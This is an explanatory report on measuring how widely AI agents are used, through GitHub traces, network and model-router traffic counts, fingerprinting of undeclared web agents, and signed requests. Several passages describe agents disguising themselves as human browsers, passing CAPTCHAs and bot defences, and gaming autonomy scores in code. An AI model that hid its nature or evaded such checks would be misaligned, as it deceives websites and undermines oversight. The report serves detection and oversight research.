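In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) looked for similar traces in 128,018 GitHub projects of all kinds. Each had at least ten stars, 100 commits, 5,000 lines of code and some recent activity. By February 21, 2026, 12% of the projects contained agent files, and commits or pull requests revealed agents in another 10%, for a total of about 22%. Many projects with agent files had no labelled commits, which suggests that commits reveal only some of the projects that use agents. If commits miss a similar share of the agent-using projects without files, nearly 29% of all the projects used agents.

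To estimate false alarms, two researchers checked each of about 400 files, 400 commits and 400 pull requests. They found no clear errors among the files, eight among the commits and one among the pull requests, plus some borderline cases. The error rate may be higher in the full sample, because Robbes and colleagues drew the checked items from projects that had both agent files and labelled commits, where a mistake is less likely than in a project with a single ambiguous trace.

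Missed cases are a bigger problem. For *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), Khosravani and Mockus searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories. In the archive's October 2025 edition, Claude Code's own account was listed as the author of 28,154 commits. Including co-author lines and other signatures raised the total to 850,157, so a study that relied on the account alone would have found 3.3% of them. Even the larger total is incomplete. GitHub's own search returned about 2.7 million commits with Claude Code's email address that month, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), though that number may include copies of projects, which Khosravani and Mockus removed.

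Which agent seems most popular also depends on the kind of trace counted. Another dataset contained 814,522 pull requests by OpenAI's Codex and 5,137 by Claude Code, but Claude Code had more commits than Codex, which had 843. Projects often combine a Codex pull request into a single commit when they accept it, which removes the agent's name.

Khosravani and Mockus checked 495 detections by hand. Matches on bot accounts were always right, configuration files were genuine 92% of the time, and message signatures were right 75% of the time in the October 2025 data and about 90% in the April 2026 data. Searching authors' names for "Claude" was unreliable because some human programmers are called Claude. None of eight matches was right in one edition, and four of eight were right in the next. The researchers say they don't know what share of all agent work they found.

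Agents are far more common in new projects than in older ones. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, applied their method to 12,794 projects created after August 2025 and found agents in 72% of them, compared with 26% of the older projects at the same date. The 72% does not describe new projects in general, because a project had to reach 100 commits and 5,000 lines within months to qualify, which is much easier with an agent. However, the researchers also saw signs of hidden use. The median commit without an agent label added 29 lines in new projects and 10 in old ones, and they doubt that people had suddenly started writing three times as much.

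The newest figure comes from *AgentTorrent* (Baltes, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026), which found configuration files for coding agents in 27% of established projects (10,944 of 40,901) in November 2026. The researchers also checked 200 projects where their software had found nothing, and one had a file that it had missed. Allowing for such misses, the share could be as high as 29%. The check was not independent, because AI agents running Claude did it, using rules that the researchers had developed with Claude Code.

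This 27% is based on files alone, unlike the 26% that Robbes and colleagues found in April. In April, files alone revealed agents in only about 15% of older projects. The comparison is consistent with continued growth, but it can't give a growth rate because the samples differ.

A configuration file or commit label doesn't show how much work an agent did. Khosravani and Mockus found Claude-labelled commits in 63.6% of the projects that had a Claude configuration file. The other projects may have used Claude without labelling the commits, or may not have used it at all. In the AgentTorrent data, 6,360 commits credited Google's Gemini, but 5,261 of them did so only because a developer had accepted a suggestion from its code review.

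### Labels that developers control

Claude Code has a setting that removes its name from commits, and some other agents may never sign at all. If a law or an employer attached consequences to the label, many developers would presumably switch it off. Developers can also credit an agent with code that people wrote, as a startup might do to seem advanced. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) explains that a co-author line is text that a developer can add to a commit message. Its researchers inspected 500 commits labelled as agent work and judged every label correct, but such an inspection would have trouble catching a forgery because a forged line looks the same as a real one.

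The records are public, but they contain people's names. A commit usually includes its author's name and email address, and the archive that Khosravani and Mockus used links the names and addresses one person has used over the years. In the study of new projects, one developer had more repositories with agent traces than Microsoft did, and the paper includes that developer's username. An employer could use the same methods to find out which job applicants rely on agents. A regulator that only wants to know how common agents are could discard the names after counting the projects.

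### Scoring autonomy from the code

Commit labels don't show how closely anyone supervised the agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy: Towards a scalable approach with code inspection* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging this from an agent's orchestration code, the program that passes messages between the model, its tools and any people involved. An assessor reads the code and scores it for impact, which covers what the agent can do and where, and for oversight, which covers how far people can follow and control its work. The paper tries this method on AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building agents, and on some applications built with it.

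Such code can be quite explicit. Early versions of AutoGen had a setting for whether the program asked a person for input at every turn, only when the conversation was about to end, or never. In the kettle agent's code, an assessor might find a payment tool, which raises the impact score, and a rule that holds every order above £10,000 for a buyer's approval, which improves oversight. The assessor doesn't have to run the agent, so the method is cheap and doesn't risk placing real orders. It could also cover thousands of public repositories, where running every agent would be impractical.

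The score describes what the code allows, which can be very different from what the agent does. The retailer may use a private settings file to override a cautious default in the repository. The score is the same whether one copy of the code is running or ten thousand. An approval step looks like strong oversight in the code, even if the buyer presses "yes" every time. The same program can also work unaided for much longer with a better model.

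A developer could easily game the score. They could write a function named "ask manager" that always returns "yes", though a careful reader of the code would catch this. They could also publish code that asks for approval and run a version that doesn't, which only an inspection of the running system would reveal. The method would therefore be more useful to an auditor who can demand the code and settings in use than to a researcher who has only the public repository.

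## Traffic counts from networks and model routers

Companies that carry traffic between other parties can count agents' activity as it happens, whereas a scan that finds an agent's control page may not show whether the agent is doing anything. A content delivery network such as Cloudflare handles visitors' requests to its customers' websites, so it could record the kettle agent opening a supplier's page. A model router such as OpenRouter could record the same agent's requests to a model for its next step.

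### Bots, crawlers and agents

A bot is any program that sends web requests automatically, even a ten-line script that checks one page every hour. A crawler is a bot that collects pages in bulk, for example to build a search engine or train an AI model. An agent that browses the web is also a bot, but an AI model controls which pages it opens and which buttons it presses.

On June 3, 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots had overtaken people on the web. Cloudflare's public tracker, Radar, showed that bots of all kinds made about 57% of requests, but SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) reported this as the share of "agentic bots". Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, who work at Cloudflare, also blurred the distinction in *Content Independence Day, one year on*. They wrote that "agent traffic" had crossed a historic threshold,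 although their figure covered all non-human traffic. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), published on September 30, separates the two. It says that automated traffic is over half of what reaches the company's customers and that agents are the fastest-growing part.

In 2025, most automated requests for web pages came from bots that Cloudflare did not class as AI. Cloudflare (2025) analysed requests for HTML, the file that holds a web page's text and layout, and found that AI bots made 4.2% of them on average. Googlebot made another 4.5%, and Cloudflare counted it separately because it crawls for both Google's search engine and its AI training. Other bots made 47.9% and people 43.5%, according to PPC Land, an advertising trade site. Rynne Whitnah of IBM similarly thinks the 2026 figure largely reflects scrapers and search indexing (IBM, *The web's top user?*).

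The crossover may not have been new. In early June 2025, other bots were 25 percentage points ahead of people in requests for HTML, so people would have made about a third of those requests, a smaller share than when Prince made his announcement a year later. A change of measure may explain this. In December 2025, Cloudflare noted that Radar's bot share covered all types of content, but Cloudflare Radar's *Worldwide Overview* now labels it as a share of requests for HTML pages. A person's browser also fetches a page's pictures and scripts, which many crawlers skip, so counting only HTML raises bots' share.

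Cloudflare's closest category to agents is "user action", which covers visits that AI systems make in response to users' questions. These visits grew more than 15-fold in 2025 according to the headline of Cloudflare's review, and 21-fold according to its text. But they began the year as the smallest category. At one point training crawlers made 32 times as many requests, so user-action visits were then at most 3% of AI crawling. Many probably just fetched a page so that ChatGPT could answer a question, and didn't fill in a form or buy anything.

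By June 2026, training accounted for 52% of requests from crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify, according to Weiss and colleagues. Crawlers that mix search, training and agent use accounted for over 36%. Search-only crawlers and user-action visits together made up less than 12%, though the mixed crawlers may also have made some visits for users.

### A 7,851% increase from a small base

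HUMAN Security, a company that protects websites from bots, publishes a separate figure for agents in *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026). The report draws on more than a quadrillion interactions with the company's customers' services in 2025, and found that traffic from agentic AI grew 7,851% in a year. It defines agentic AI as autonomous systems that navigate pages, complete forms and carry out transactions, and includes browsers with built-in agents, such as Perplexity's Comet.

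An increase of 7,851% multiplies a number by about 80. HUMAN Security acknowledges that the 2024 volume was very low, and by December 2025 agents still made up only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic. The table below applies the report's other percentages to a website that received 1,000 AI-driven requests in January 2025, to show roughly how much each category added.

| Category | January 2025 | December 2025 | Increase |
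|---|---|---|---|
| Training crawlers | 900 | 2,120 | 1,220 |
| Scrapers that fetch current information for AI products | 100 | 690 | 590 |
| Agents | close to 0 | 50 | 50 |
| All AI-driven traffic | 1,000 | 2,870 | 1,870 |

Agent traffic grew much faster than any other kind but accounted for less than 3% of the increase. Its growth percentage is also unstable because the starting figure was tiny. If HUMAN Security's software had recognised twice as much agent traffic in 2024, growth to the same 2025 level would have been about 3,900%.

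If agent traffic grew 80-fold again and other AI-driven traffic stayed the same, agents would go from a small share of AI-driven traffic to 58%. That is unlikely within one year, because the growth in 2025 came partly from the launch of several agent products, whose traffic started near zero.

The 1.7% is also a share of AI-driven traffic, which is a small part of all traffic. In MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster*, a HUMAN Security executive says that agents produced about 2% of the online traffic the company observed. If AI bots had the same share of traffic on HUMAN Security's network as on Cloudflare's, 4.2%, agents' share of all traffic would be closer to 0.07%, or one request in 1,400.

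The report's breakdown of where agents went may be its most useful part. Product and search pages received 77% of agent traffic, account pages 8.8%, login pages 5% and checkout pages 2.3%. HUMAN Security treats the checkout visits as evidence that agents are completing purchases "without direct human involvement", but they don't prove it, because the user of an agentic browser can take over and press the payment button.

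### Tokens, requests and agents

Model routers count tokens rather than page visits. A token is a unit of text that models process, typically a short word or part of a longer one, and providers usually charge by the token. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter. The records included the time, the model and the number of tokens for each request, and whether it ended with the model calling a tool, but not the text itself.

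Requests that ended in a tool call accounted for about 15% of tokens by late 2025. The share rose all year, apart from a spike in May that Aubakirova and colleagues attribute largely to one large account. The measure excludes requests in which the model had tools but didn't use them, as well as the last step of many agents' runs, when the model reports its result in plain text.

The share of requests to Anthropic's models through OpenRouter that ended in a tool call rose from under 5% to over 25% in 12 months, according to SaaStr, a publication about the software business. This figure covers only one company's models, so it doesn't contradict the 15%.

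Token and request counts cannot be converted into a number of agents. Suppose the kettle agent starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions and each step adds 500 tokens to the conversation. Every request contains the conversation so far, so a job with ten requests sends 42,500 tokens to the model. A job with 20 requests sends 135,000, more than three times as many, but still involves only one agent. The supplier's website might record six page visits in both cases.

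Growth in tokens can also come from longer requests. Between early 2024 and late 2025, the average input on OpenRouter grew from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000, mainly because of programming. Total tokens would have roughly quadrupled even if the number of requests had not changed. Heavy use by a few people also raises token counts. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex produced 63% of the output tokens at outside organisations, although only about 17% of active users there used it.

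Newer OpenRouter figures come from an August 2026 newsletter by the venture capital firm a16z. As PPC Land reports, agents were using nearly five times as many tokens as people, and their use had grown about 14-fold since February. More than 85% of the agents' tokens were cached, meaning the model had processed the same text in an earlier request. One OpenAI model costs $4.00 per million ordinary input tokens but $0.40 per million cached ones, according to eWeek's *AI Agents Use 5 Times More LLM Tokens Than Humans*.

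Agents used fewer than 0.75 new, uncached tokens for every token that people used. The count for people includes some cached text, so this comparison understates agents' relative use, but it shows that the five-to-one ratio depends heavily on agents resending the same history.

A ratio of five to one means agents used about 83% of the tokens. The earlier 15% covered only requests that ended in a tool call, so the two figures don't show that agents' share rose from 15% to 83% in under a year. PPC Land doesn't explain how OpenRouter separated agents from people in the newer figures. Program names on OpenRouter are also partly self-declared. Willison (2025) explains in *Usage charts for my LLM tool against OpenRouter* that a program can credit itself with its token use by adding optional labels to its requests.

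### Billing address and place of use

Aubakirova and colleagues used each account's billing location to assign it to a country, because they considered billing location more reliable than internet addresses. They acknowledge that a company may pay centrally for staff in several countries. If an American parent company paid the Leeds retailer's OpenRouter bill, the kettle agent would count as American even though it bought kettles for shops in Yorkshire.

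Cloudflare instead locates bot traffic by where the web request originates. It traced 40% of bot traffic in 2025 to the United States, and a quarter of the world total to Amazon's and Google's clouds combined. Billing location is a better guide to who pays for agents, and request origin to which data centres host them, but neither shows which country's people the agents affect.

### Coverage, false names and shifting categories

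Each company can count only its customers' traffic. More than 20% of the web uses Cloudflare's network, according to Weiss and colleagues, and that is enough to show broad trends. HUMAN Security's customers are a narrower group. Retail, media and travel received more than 95% of the AI-driven traffic in its data, partly because of which businesses buy its protection.

OpenRouter's data is probably not representative of all model use, although Aubakirova and colleagues describe it as representative because of its scale and diversity. A firm that has settled on one provider has little need for a router. In late 2025, OpenRouter handled just over a trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's API alone averaged about 8.6 trillion in October, according to a16z's *The State of AI*. The data also excludes models run on people's own machines, and Aubakirova and colleagues warn that total use of small models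 may have grown even as their share on OpenRouter fell.

False names can make the web counts too high or too low. HUMAN Security found that a significant portion of requests labelled as coming from ChatGPT, Mistral or Perplexity bots came from somewhere else, because impostors use well-known names to get past websites' defences. Cloudflare checks the bots it lists as verified, either by their internet addresses or by signatures on their requests. Agents that use an ordinary browser's name count as people unless the website recognises them by other means. If more sites block agents that identify themselves, more agents could switch to browser names, and the count could fall while use rises.

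The two companies also sort the same traffic differently. Cloudflare counts a ChatGPT-User visit, in which ChatGPT looks up a page for somebody, as user action. HUMAN Security includes such look-ups in its definition of a scraper. Over the whole of 2025, ChatGPT-User alone produced 31.8% of the AI-driven traffic HUMAN Security saw, and agents produced less than 1%. Counting ChatGPT-User as an agent would have raised the agents' share to about a third.

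All the companies that publish web counts benefit commercially from a growing bot problem. When HUMAN Security (2026) announced its report, it said businesses need a new "trust layer" to tell good agents from bad ones, which is a product it sells. Cloudflare offers website owners tools to block bots or charge them for access. On an earnings call in August, its chief financial officer predicted a 1,000-fold increase in bot traffic, according to TechSpot's *Cloudflare says humans could become a "rounding error"* (2026). Thales, which also sells bot protection, put bots at 53% of traffic in its 2026 report, according to Shadow AI Watch. The rough agreement between the companies' figures makes it believable that about half of web traffic is automated, but it doesn't help establish how much of that comes from agents.

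These companies can mislead without falsifying anything by choosing which number to put in the headline. HUMAN Security lists the 7,851% growth figure among its key findings and gives the 1.7% figure several pages later. Fortune (2026) covered the growth figure and also quoted a PitchBook analyst who said a lot of information was missing.

Outsiders can cheaply inflate web traffic counts with a script that requests pages under an agent's name. Inflating token counts usually costs money, though less with free models.

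### What each company learns about users

A content delivery network usually decrypts traffic to filter it, so it can read what people send to its customers' websites as well as see which pages they visit. Cloudflare serves so many sites that it could also work out that one internet address had visited the websites of a clinic, a bank and a newspaper. The published totals don't show what individual visitors sent or which pages and sites they visited.

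Bot-defence software tracks behaviour more closely. HUMAN Security's researchers describe how an AI browser agent tried 11 times to add payment cards and six times to pay across two sessions, then tried to spend loyalty points. This detail helps to catch fraud, but the software also monitors honest customers as they log in and shop.

OpenRouter keeps billing records and also handles the text of every request on its way to the model. For *State of AI*, it classified about 0.25% of prompts by topic and gave the researchers only the categories. These prompts came from users who had agreed to share data in return for lower prices. The classifier read at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. This limit protects users somewhat, but it suits chatbots better than agents, whose prompts often begin with long instructions that apply to every task. The first 1,000 characters of the kettle agent's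 prompt might cover only the retailer's purchasing rules and not the order it was about to place.

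## Recognising undeclared agents by their fingerprints

Traffic counts usually record an agent as a person if it uses an ordinary browser's name. Many agents do this by default because they work inside Chrome or a similar browser. An agent that gives its real name may also lose access. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) requested pages from the 10,000 most popular websites with two visitors that differed only in their user-agent strings. About 21% of the sites served the visitor identified as Chrome but refused the one identified as ChatGPT-User. Some sites check whether such names are genuine, and the researchers' ChatGPT-User was fake. A genuine Anthropic fetcher received 77% of the pages that had been refused to the researchers' imitation of it. The incentive to hide is therefore strongest for small developers whose agents' names websites can't verify.

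A website can still look for a fingerprint, a pattern in a visitor's connection, browser or behaviour that shows what kind of software the visitor is. It needs no help from the agent's developer or the model provider to do this. The supplier might detect the kettle agent this way even if the retailer ran it on an open-weight model in its back office, where no provider could log it.

### What a website can observe

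The supplier's website first receives the visitor's internet address. An address that belongs to a data centre suggests the visitor is software, because few people browse from there, but an agent running on the retailer's office computer has the same address as the staff.

Before a browser and a website can encrypt their traffic, the browser sends an unencrypted message listing the encryption methods it supports, in order of preference. Programs built from different software libraries send different lists. *When Handshakes Tell the Truth* (Jarad and Bicakci, 2026) gives the example of a visitor that claims to be Chrome on an iPhone but whose opening message matches another library. The message can also reflect the machine more than the agent. In *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), six agents fell into two groups by the order of their lists, probably because some ran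 on processors with built-in support for one of the methods.

Each request for a page carries headers, short lines that give details such as the browser's name, the user's preferred language and the kind of file the browser wants. Kang and colleagues found that 89% of the requests from Browser Use, an open-source agent, had headers that no ordinary browser would send together. Agents also differ in the timing of their requests. Google's agent sent them slowly and evenly, while OpenAI's sent short bursts with long pauses between them.

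Once a page has loaded, a script on it can read browser traits such as the screen size, the installed fonts and the number of processor cores. Two separate research teams recorded 13 cores and a screen of 1,280 by 960 pixels for ChatGPT Agent, which runs on OpenAI's machines.

The script can also record behaviour. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared the typing, scrolling and mouse movements of seven agents with those of people. Three of the agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Perplexity's Comet, pasted whole answers into forms. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted with the Windows keyboard shortcut. Meta's agent, Manus, pressed keys one at a time, an average of 1.4 milliseconds apart. People typed much more slowly and irregularly, and often pressed one key before releasing the last. All seven agents moved the pointer to a button in a single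 jump, whereas a person's mouse leaves a continuous trail. The agents also tended to scroll in jumps.

### Three tests on purpose-built websites

Kang and colleagues tested three open-source agents (AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern) and the computer-operating agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each agent made 30 visits to a website with seven pages of small tasks, such as finding a button that appears only when the pointer passes over a panel. Thirty people did the same tasks, and three traditional crawlers made 30 visits each. The researchers trained a classifier on 29 visits of each kind and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until they had tested it on every visit.

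With behavioural data, the classifier identified every agent and every person correctly. The paper's summary includes crawlers in this 100% figure, but the researchers left them out of the behavioural and combined tests because crawlers don't run the script that records behaviour. The classifier recognised crawlers almost perfectly from their connections and headers alone.

Most of the results are F1 scores, which take account of two kinds of error. Precision is the share of visits labelled "Skyvern" that really came from Skyvern. Recall is the share of Skyvern's visits that the classifier labelled "Skyvern". The score combines them:

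F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose Skyvern makes 80 visits. The classifier labels 100 visits "Skyvern" and is right about 60 of them. Precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75, and F1 is about 0.67. A perfect classifier scores 1. When classifiers must tell several agents apart, researchers usually calculate an F1 score for each agent and report the average.

After three requests, the average F1 score was only somewhat above 0.6, even with every kind of signal combined. A website deciding whether to serve a page has little more evidence than those first requests, because most of the behaviour comes later. With only connection data or only headers, the classifier often failed to separate the commercial agents, which looked almost identical at that level, and it never recognised Google's agent.

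Wang and colleagues collected more data, with 1,000 runs by each agent and repeated visits by 56 undergraduates. The tasks were booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. Behaviour was again a much better guide than browser traits, which often depended on the computer. Three agents had identical browser traits when they ran on the same MacBook.

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a website could learn about its visitors without watching their behaviour. In January and February 2026, the researchers sent six agents and several older automation programs to a set of test websites, visited the sites themselves, and analysed 1,383 visits in total. Opening messages alone were a poor guide, but browser traits identified most of the agents. Agents running in the cloud were the easiest to recognise. Those on a user's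 own machine often sent the same opening message as the user's browser, so browser traits were the main way to tell them apart from people.

The table gives the average F1 score for each kind of signal. A dash means that the researchers did not test that signal separately.

| Signal | Kang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Fayolle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet address | – | – | 0.54 |
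| Request timing | 0.85 | – | – |
| Opening message | 0.74 | – | 0.42 |
| Request headers | 0.79 | – | – |
| Browser traits | – | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Behaviour | 1.00 | above 0.99 | – |
| All signals tested | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The scores in a row are only roughly comparable. For opening messages, Kang and colleagues used 36 details of each connection, while Fayolle and colleagues used a single standard summary. Fayolle and colleagues also counted headers among the browser traits.

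Existing defences did worse than the researchers' classifiers. Wang and colleagues switched on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots and sent all seven agents to their website. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself. The other six completed their tasks. The test didn't cover Cloudflare's paid service, so it is weak evidence about the company's best technology. But Fayolle and colleagues tried a wider range of defences, including two CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to keep out bots). OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome each got past every defence with at least one model.

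### Why laboratory accuracy does not carry over

The classifiers in these studies could label a visitor only as a person or as one of a fixed list of agents, so they would mislabel any new agent. A website's owner would not learn that a new product had arrived, and a regulator could count its visits as a rival product's.

Behaviour also depends on the task. Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on two of three tasks and tested it on the third. With behaviour alone, its F1 score fell from above 0.99 to 0.80 on the forum task, 0.74 on shopping and 0.63 on flight booking. Adding browser traits kept the score above 0.93, but this may be partly because the agents used the same few machines in training and testing. On the open web, the same agent runs on thousands of different computers.

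The human comparison groups were narrow. To protect participants' privacy, Kang and colleagues kept their internet addresses out of the records by having all 30 people use one laptop that belonged to the research team. The connection data for "humans" therefore describe a single computer. Fayolle and colleagues served as their own human participants, using two Linux laptops. Wang and colleagues let undergraduates use their own computers, which is more realistic, but undergraduates are not typical of online shoppers.

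Each software update can change an agent's fingerprint. Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools change noticeably within four months, and ChatGPT Agent's browser traits changed while Wang and colleagues were studying it. Wang's team found that it pasted text, whereas Kang and colleagues found that OpenAI's agent typed each character. The two teams may have tested different products or versions, but a detector trained on one team's data could easily have misclassified the other's agent. None of the three studies trained a classifier on one version of an agent and tested it on a later one.

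A detector may also be recognising automation in general. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026), three of four classifiers that had only the labels "human" and "bot" labelled between 30% and 39% of agent sessions as human. Adding an "agent" label eliminated these errors. However, the pattern that identified the agents came from Playwright, the software that operated the browser, not the AI model's reasoning. An ordinary script can use Playwright too. The bots were simulated, so the study doesn't show how well the method would separate real scripts from agents. The human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs while the agents did other tasks, which may have made humans and agents easier to tell apart.

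Xu and Li (2026) used working scripts in *Proof-of-Agentness*, recording 720 visits by 12 people, six kinds of bot and three kinds of agent. Their classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy on tasks not included in training. This is encouraging, but the sample was small, and they warn that agents and scripts often use the same tools and leave overlapping patterns. They also tried a reverse CAPTCHA, a reading test that language models pass easily and simple scripts fail. Eight models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens. Such a test could keep scripts out of a service meant for agents, but it wouldn't expose an agent posing as a person, because people can read too.

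Developers can also make agents imitate human traits. Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026), in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, built such an agent, and it passed every check in their benchmark. Earlier findings that agents remain detectable therefore hold only for agents whose developers make less effort to hide them. Fayolle and colleagues, however, found that the "stealth" modes of some commercial and open-source tools made them easier to spot, because the disguise introduced contradictions. Even so, a count based on fingerprints will tend to miss the agents whose developers have worked hardest to hide them, and these may include the ones a regulator most wants to find.

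### False alarms when agents are rare

Even a detector that kept its laboratory accuracy would make many mistakes on a real website, because most visitors are people. Suppose a website receives 100,000 visits and agents make 0.5% of them, which is within the range of 0.07% to 2% that HUMAN Security's traffic figures suggest. If the detector catches 99% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people, it flags 495 of the 500 agent visits and 995 of the 99,500 human ones. Only 33% of the 1,490 flagged visits come from agents.

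In a test with equal numbers of agents and people, 99% of the flagged visits would come from agents. The same detector would have an F1 score for agents of 0.99 in that test and 0.50 on the real website.

*Rethinking Fingerprinting* (Crichton, Cranor and Christin, 2025) points out a flaw in how an earlier study tested a method for recognising returning browsers. The method had an error rate of only 0.61%, but its developers had tested it on equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs of fingerprints. Non-matching pairs are vastly more common among real users, so false matches would far outnumber true ones.

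A regulator that wants only a total doesn't need to know which flags are wrong, because it can correct for the expected errors:

agents' share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (1.49% − 1%) / (99% − 1%), or 0.5%, which is the agents' true share. But the correction works only if the regulator knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. If it assumed 1% and the true rate was 1.5%, the formula would give about 1%, double the true share. If the true rate was 0.5%, the formula would give about zero.

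Small studies can't establish that precision. A detector that wrongly flags none of 30 people could still have a false-alarm rate of nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In the example, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one in 1,800 human visits if nine in ten flagged visits were to come from agents. To demonstrate a rate that low, researchers would need roughly 5,400 independent human visits with no false alarms.

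### What the same signals reveal about people

The website in the example has to monitor 99,500 visits by people to find 500 agents. The most accurate signals are also the most intrusive, since the script has to record how each visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse. Kang and colleagues note that researchers have used the same signals to identify individuals. A website could reduce the intrusion by analysing typing inside the visitor's browser and collecting only a score, but it would then have to trust a score calculated on a machine that the agent's owner may control.

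Kang and colleagues also cite the study by Crichton and colleagues, which covered about 150,000 people's browsing a day over two years. It examined whether a tracking company that loses track of someone, for example after they delete their cookies, can identify them again from their browsing. Within 60 seconds of starting to browse again, users lost 78% to 85% of their anonymity on average, which in effect means the pool of people they might be shrank by that much. After ten minutes they had lost 90%. With more than ten days of browsing data, the method identified the right person in 71.5% of cases.

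That study's method relied on which websites people visited, not on their typing or mouse movements. A kitchenware supplier couldn't follow people this way because it sees only the visits to its own website, but a company that runs detection scripts on thousands of websites could. The study is therefore mainly a warning about pooling data across websites, although typing and mouse records carry their own risk on a single website.

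False alarms would also be more common for people who dictate text or navigate by keyboard or voice. Dictation may fill a whole text box at once, and keyboard or voice navigation may leave no mouse trail. Both look like agent behaviour by the signals that worked best in the laboratory, and none of the three studies reports results for users of assistive software. An overall false-alarm rate can hide this problem completely. If 1% of human visitors use dictation software, and a detector flags all of them and no other humans, its false-alarm rate is 1%, the same as in the example above.

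In other cases the assistive software is itself an agent. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) lists automated accessibility tools among the useful applications of web agents, and notes that many websites respond to any suspected automation with blanket refusals or CAPTCHAs. A person who relies on an agent to read and fill in forms could lose access to a bank or a clinic even when the detector correctly identifies the agent.

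### Who could count agents across websites

One website's records give little information about agents in general. The supplier might learn that agents place a tenth of its kettle orders, but a bank or a newspaper would have different visitors. Xu and Li suggest that companies with a broad view of web traffic may have an advantage in building detectors, because training requires large and varied data. Cloudflare and HUMAN Security have such a view. Google Cloud says it is building models that divide traffic into "agentic" and "non-agentic", using what Google observes worldwide.

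These companies are the obvious partners for a regulator, despite their commercial interest in high counts. But their choices can change what they measure, because refusing agents access gives them a reason to hide. Chen and colleagues found that a few intermediaries are responsible for most of these refusals, and that 88% of the refusals in the study were not mentioned in the websites' published rules for bots.

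Each company could send the regulator monthly totals instead of the fingerprints themselves. It would report all visits and suspected agent visits for each type of website, along with its detector's error rates. The combined totals would count visits, which could far outnumber agents. For example, if the kettle agent compared prices at six suppliers, it would be counted six times. Removing the duplicates would require an identifier that follows each visitor across websites, which would create the kind of tracking that Crichton and colleagues warn about. For most purposes, a regulator would do better to accept a count of visits, although this, like other traffic counts, would not measure autonomy.

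The regulator could check the companies' error rates by sending known agents to websites the companies protect and measuring what share each detector catches. It would have to repeat this after major updates and include some agents the companies had never seen. To measure false alarms, it would need thousands of volunteers browsing on their own computers, including enough users of screen readers, dictation and other assistive software to calculate a separate error rate for that group. Signed requests would avoid much of this work for agents whose developers are willing to identify them.

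## Agents that sign their requests, and the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity

A website can ask agents to identify themselves instead of studying how visitors type and scroll. A user-agent string is weak identification because anyone can copy one. Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, adds a cryptographic signature to each request, which an impostor can't forge without the operator's secret key. It identifies only the agents whose operators choose to sign, and the lawsuit between Amazon and Perplexity shows why some operators would rather not sign.

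### How Web Bot Auth works

The newest version of the standard is *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google. Suppose the retailer wants its kettle agent to sign requests to the supplier's website.

The retailer first generates two mathematically linked keys, a private key for making signatures and a public key for checking them. It keeps the private key secret and shares the public key, since nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

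The retailer then publishes the public key in a file called a key directory, at a standard location on its website. The site must use HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, so that the supplier can confirm whose site it is reading.

Each time the agent requests a page, its software assembles a short text from parts of the request and signs it with the private key. The text must identify the supplier's website and the location of the retailer's keys, and it includes the times when the signature takes effect and expires. The software sends the result in three extra headers.

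The supplier's server reads the headers, fetches the public key, rebuilds the same text from the request it received and checks the signature against it. The check fails if someone has changed a signed part or used a different key. The server can store the directory for later requests. A company that handles the site's traffic, such as Cloudflare, can do the checking instead.

A signed request might look like this, with words in capitals standing for longer values:

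```
GET /kettles/steel HTTP/1.1
Host: supplier.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="RETAILER-WEBSITE"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796090400; expires=1796090700;
    keyid="KEY-THUMBPRINT"; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:SIGNATURE-VALUE:
```

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `GET` and `Host` | An ordinary request for the supplier's page about steel kettles |
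| `Signature-Agent` | The website where the supplier can find the public key |
| `"@authority"` | The signature covers the supplier's site name, so it won't work on another site |
| `"@method" "@path"` | It also covers the type of request and the page (optional) |
| `"signature-agent";key="sig1"` | It covers the retailer's website, so nobody can substitute another |
| `created` and `expires` | The signature is valid from 2:00 to 2:05 a.m. on December 1, 2026, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
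| `keyid` | A short code, calculated from the key, that shows which key to use |
| `tag` | A label for this use of signatures |
| `Signature` | The signature itself |

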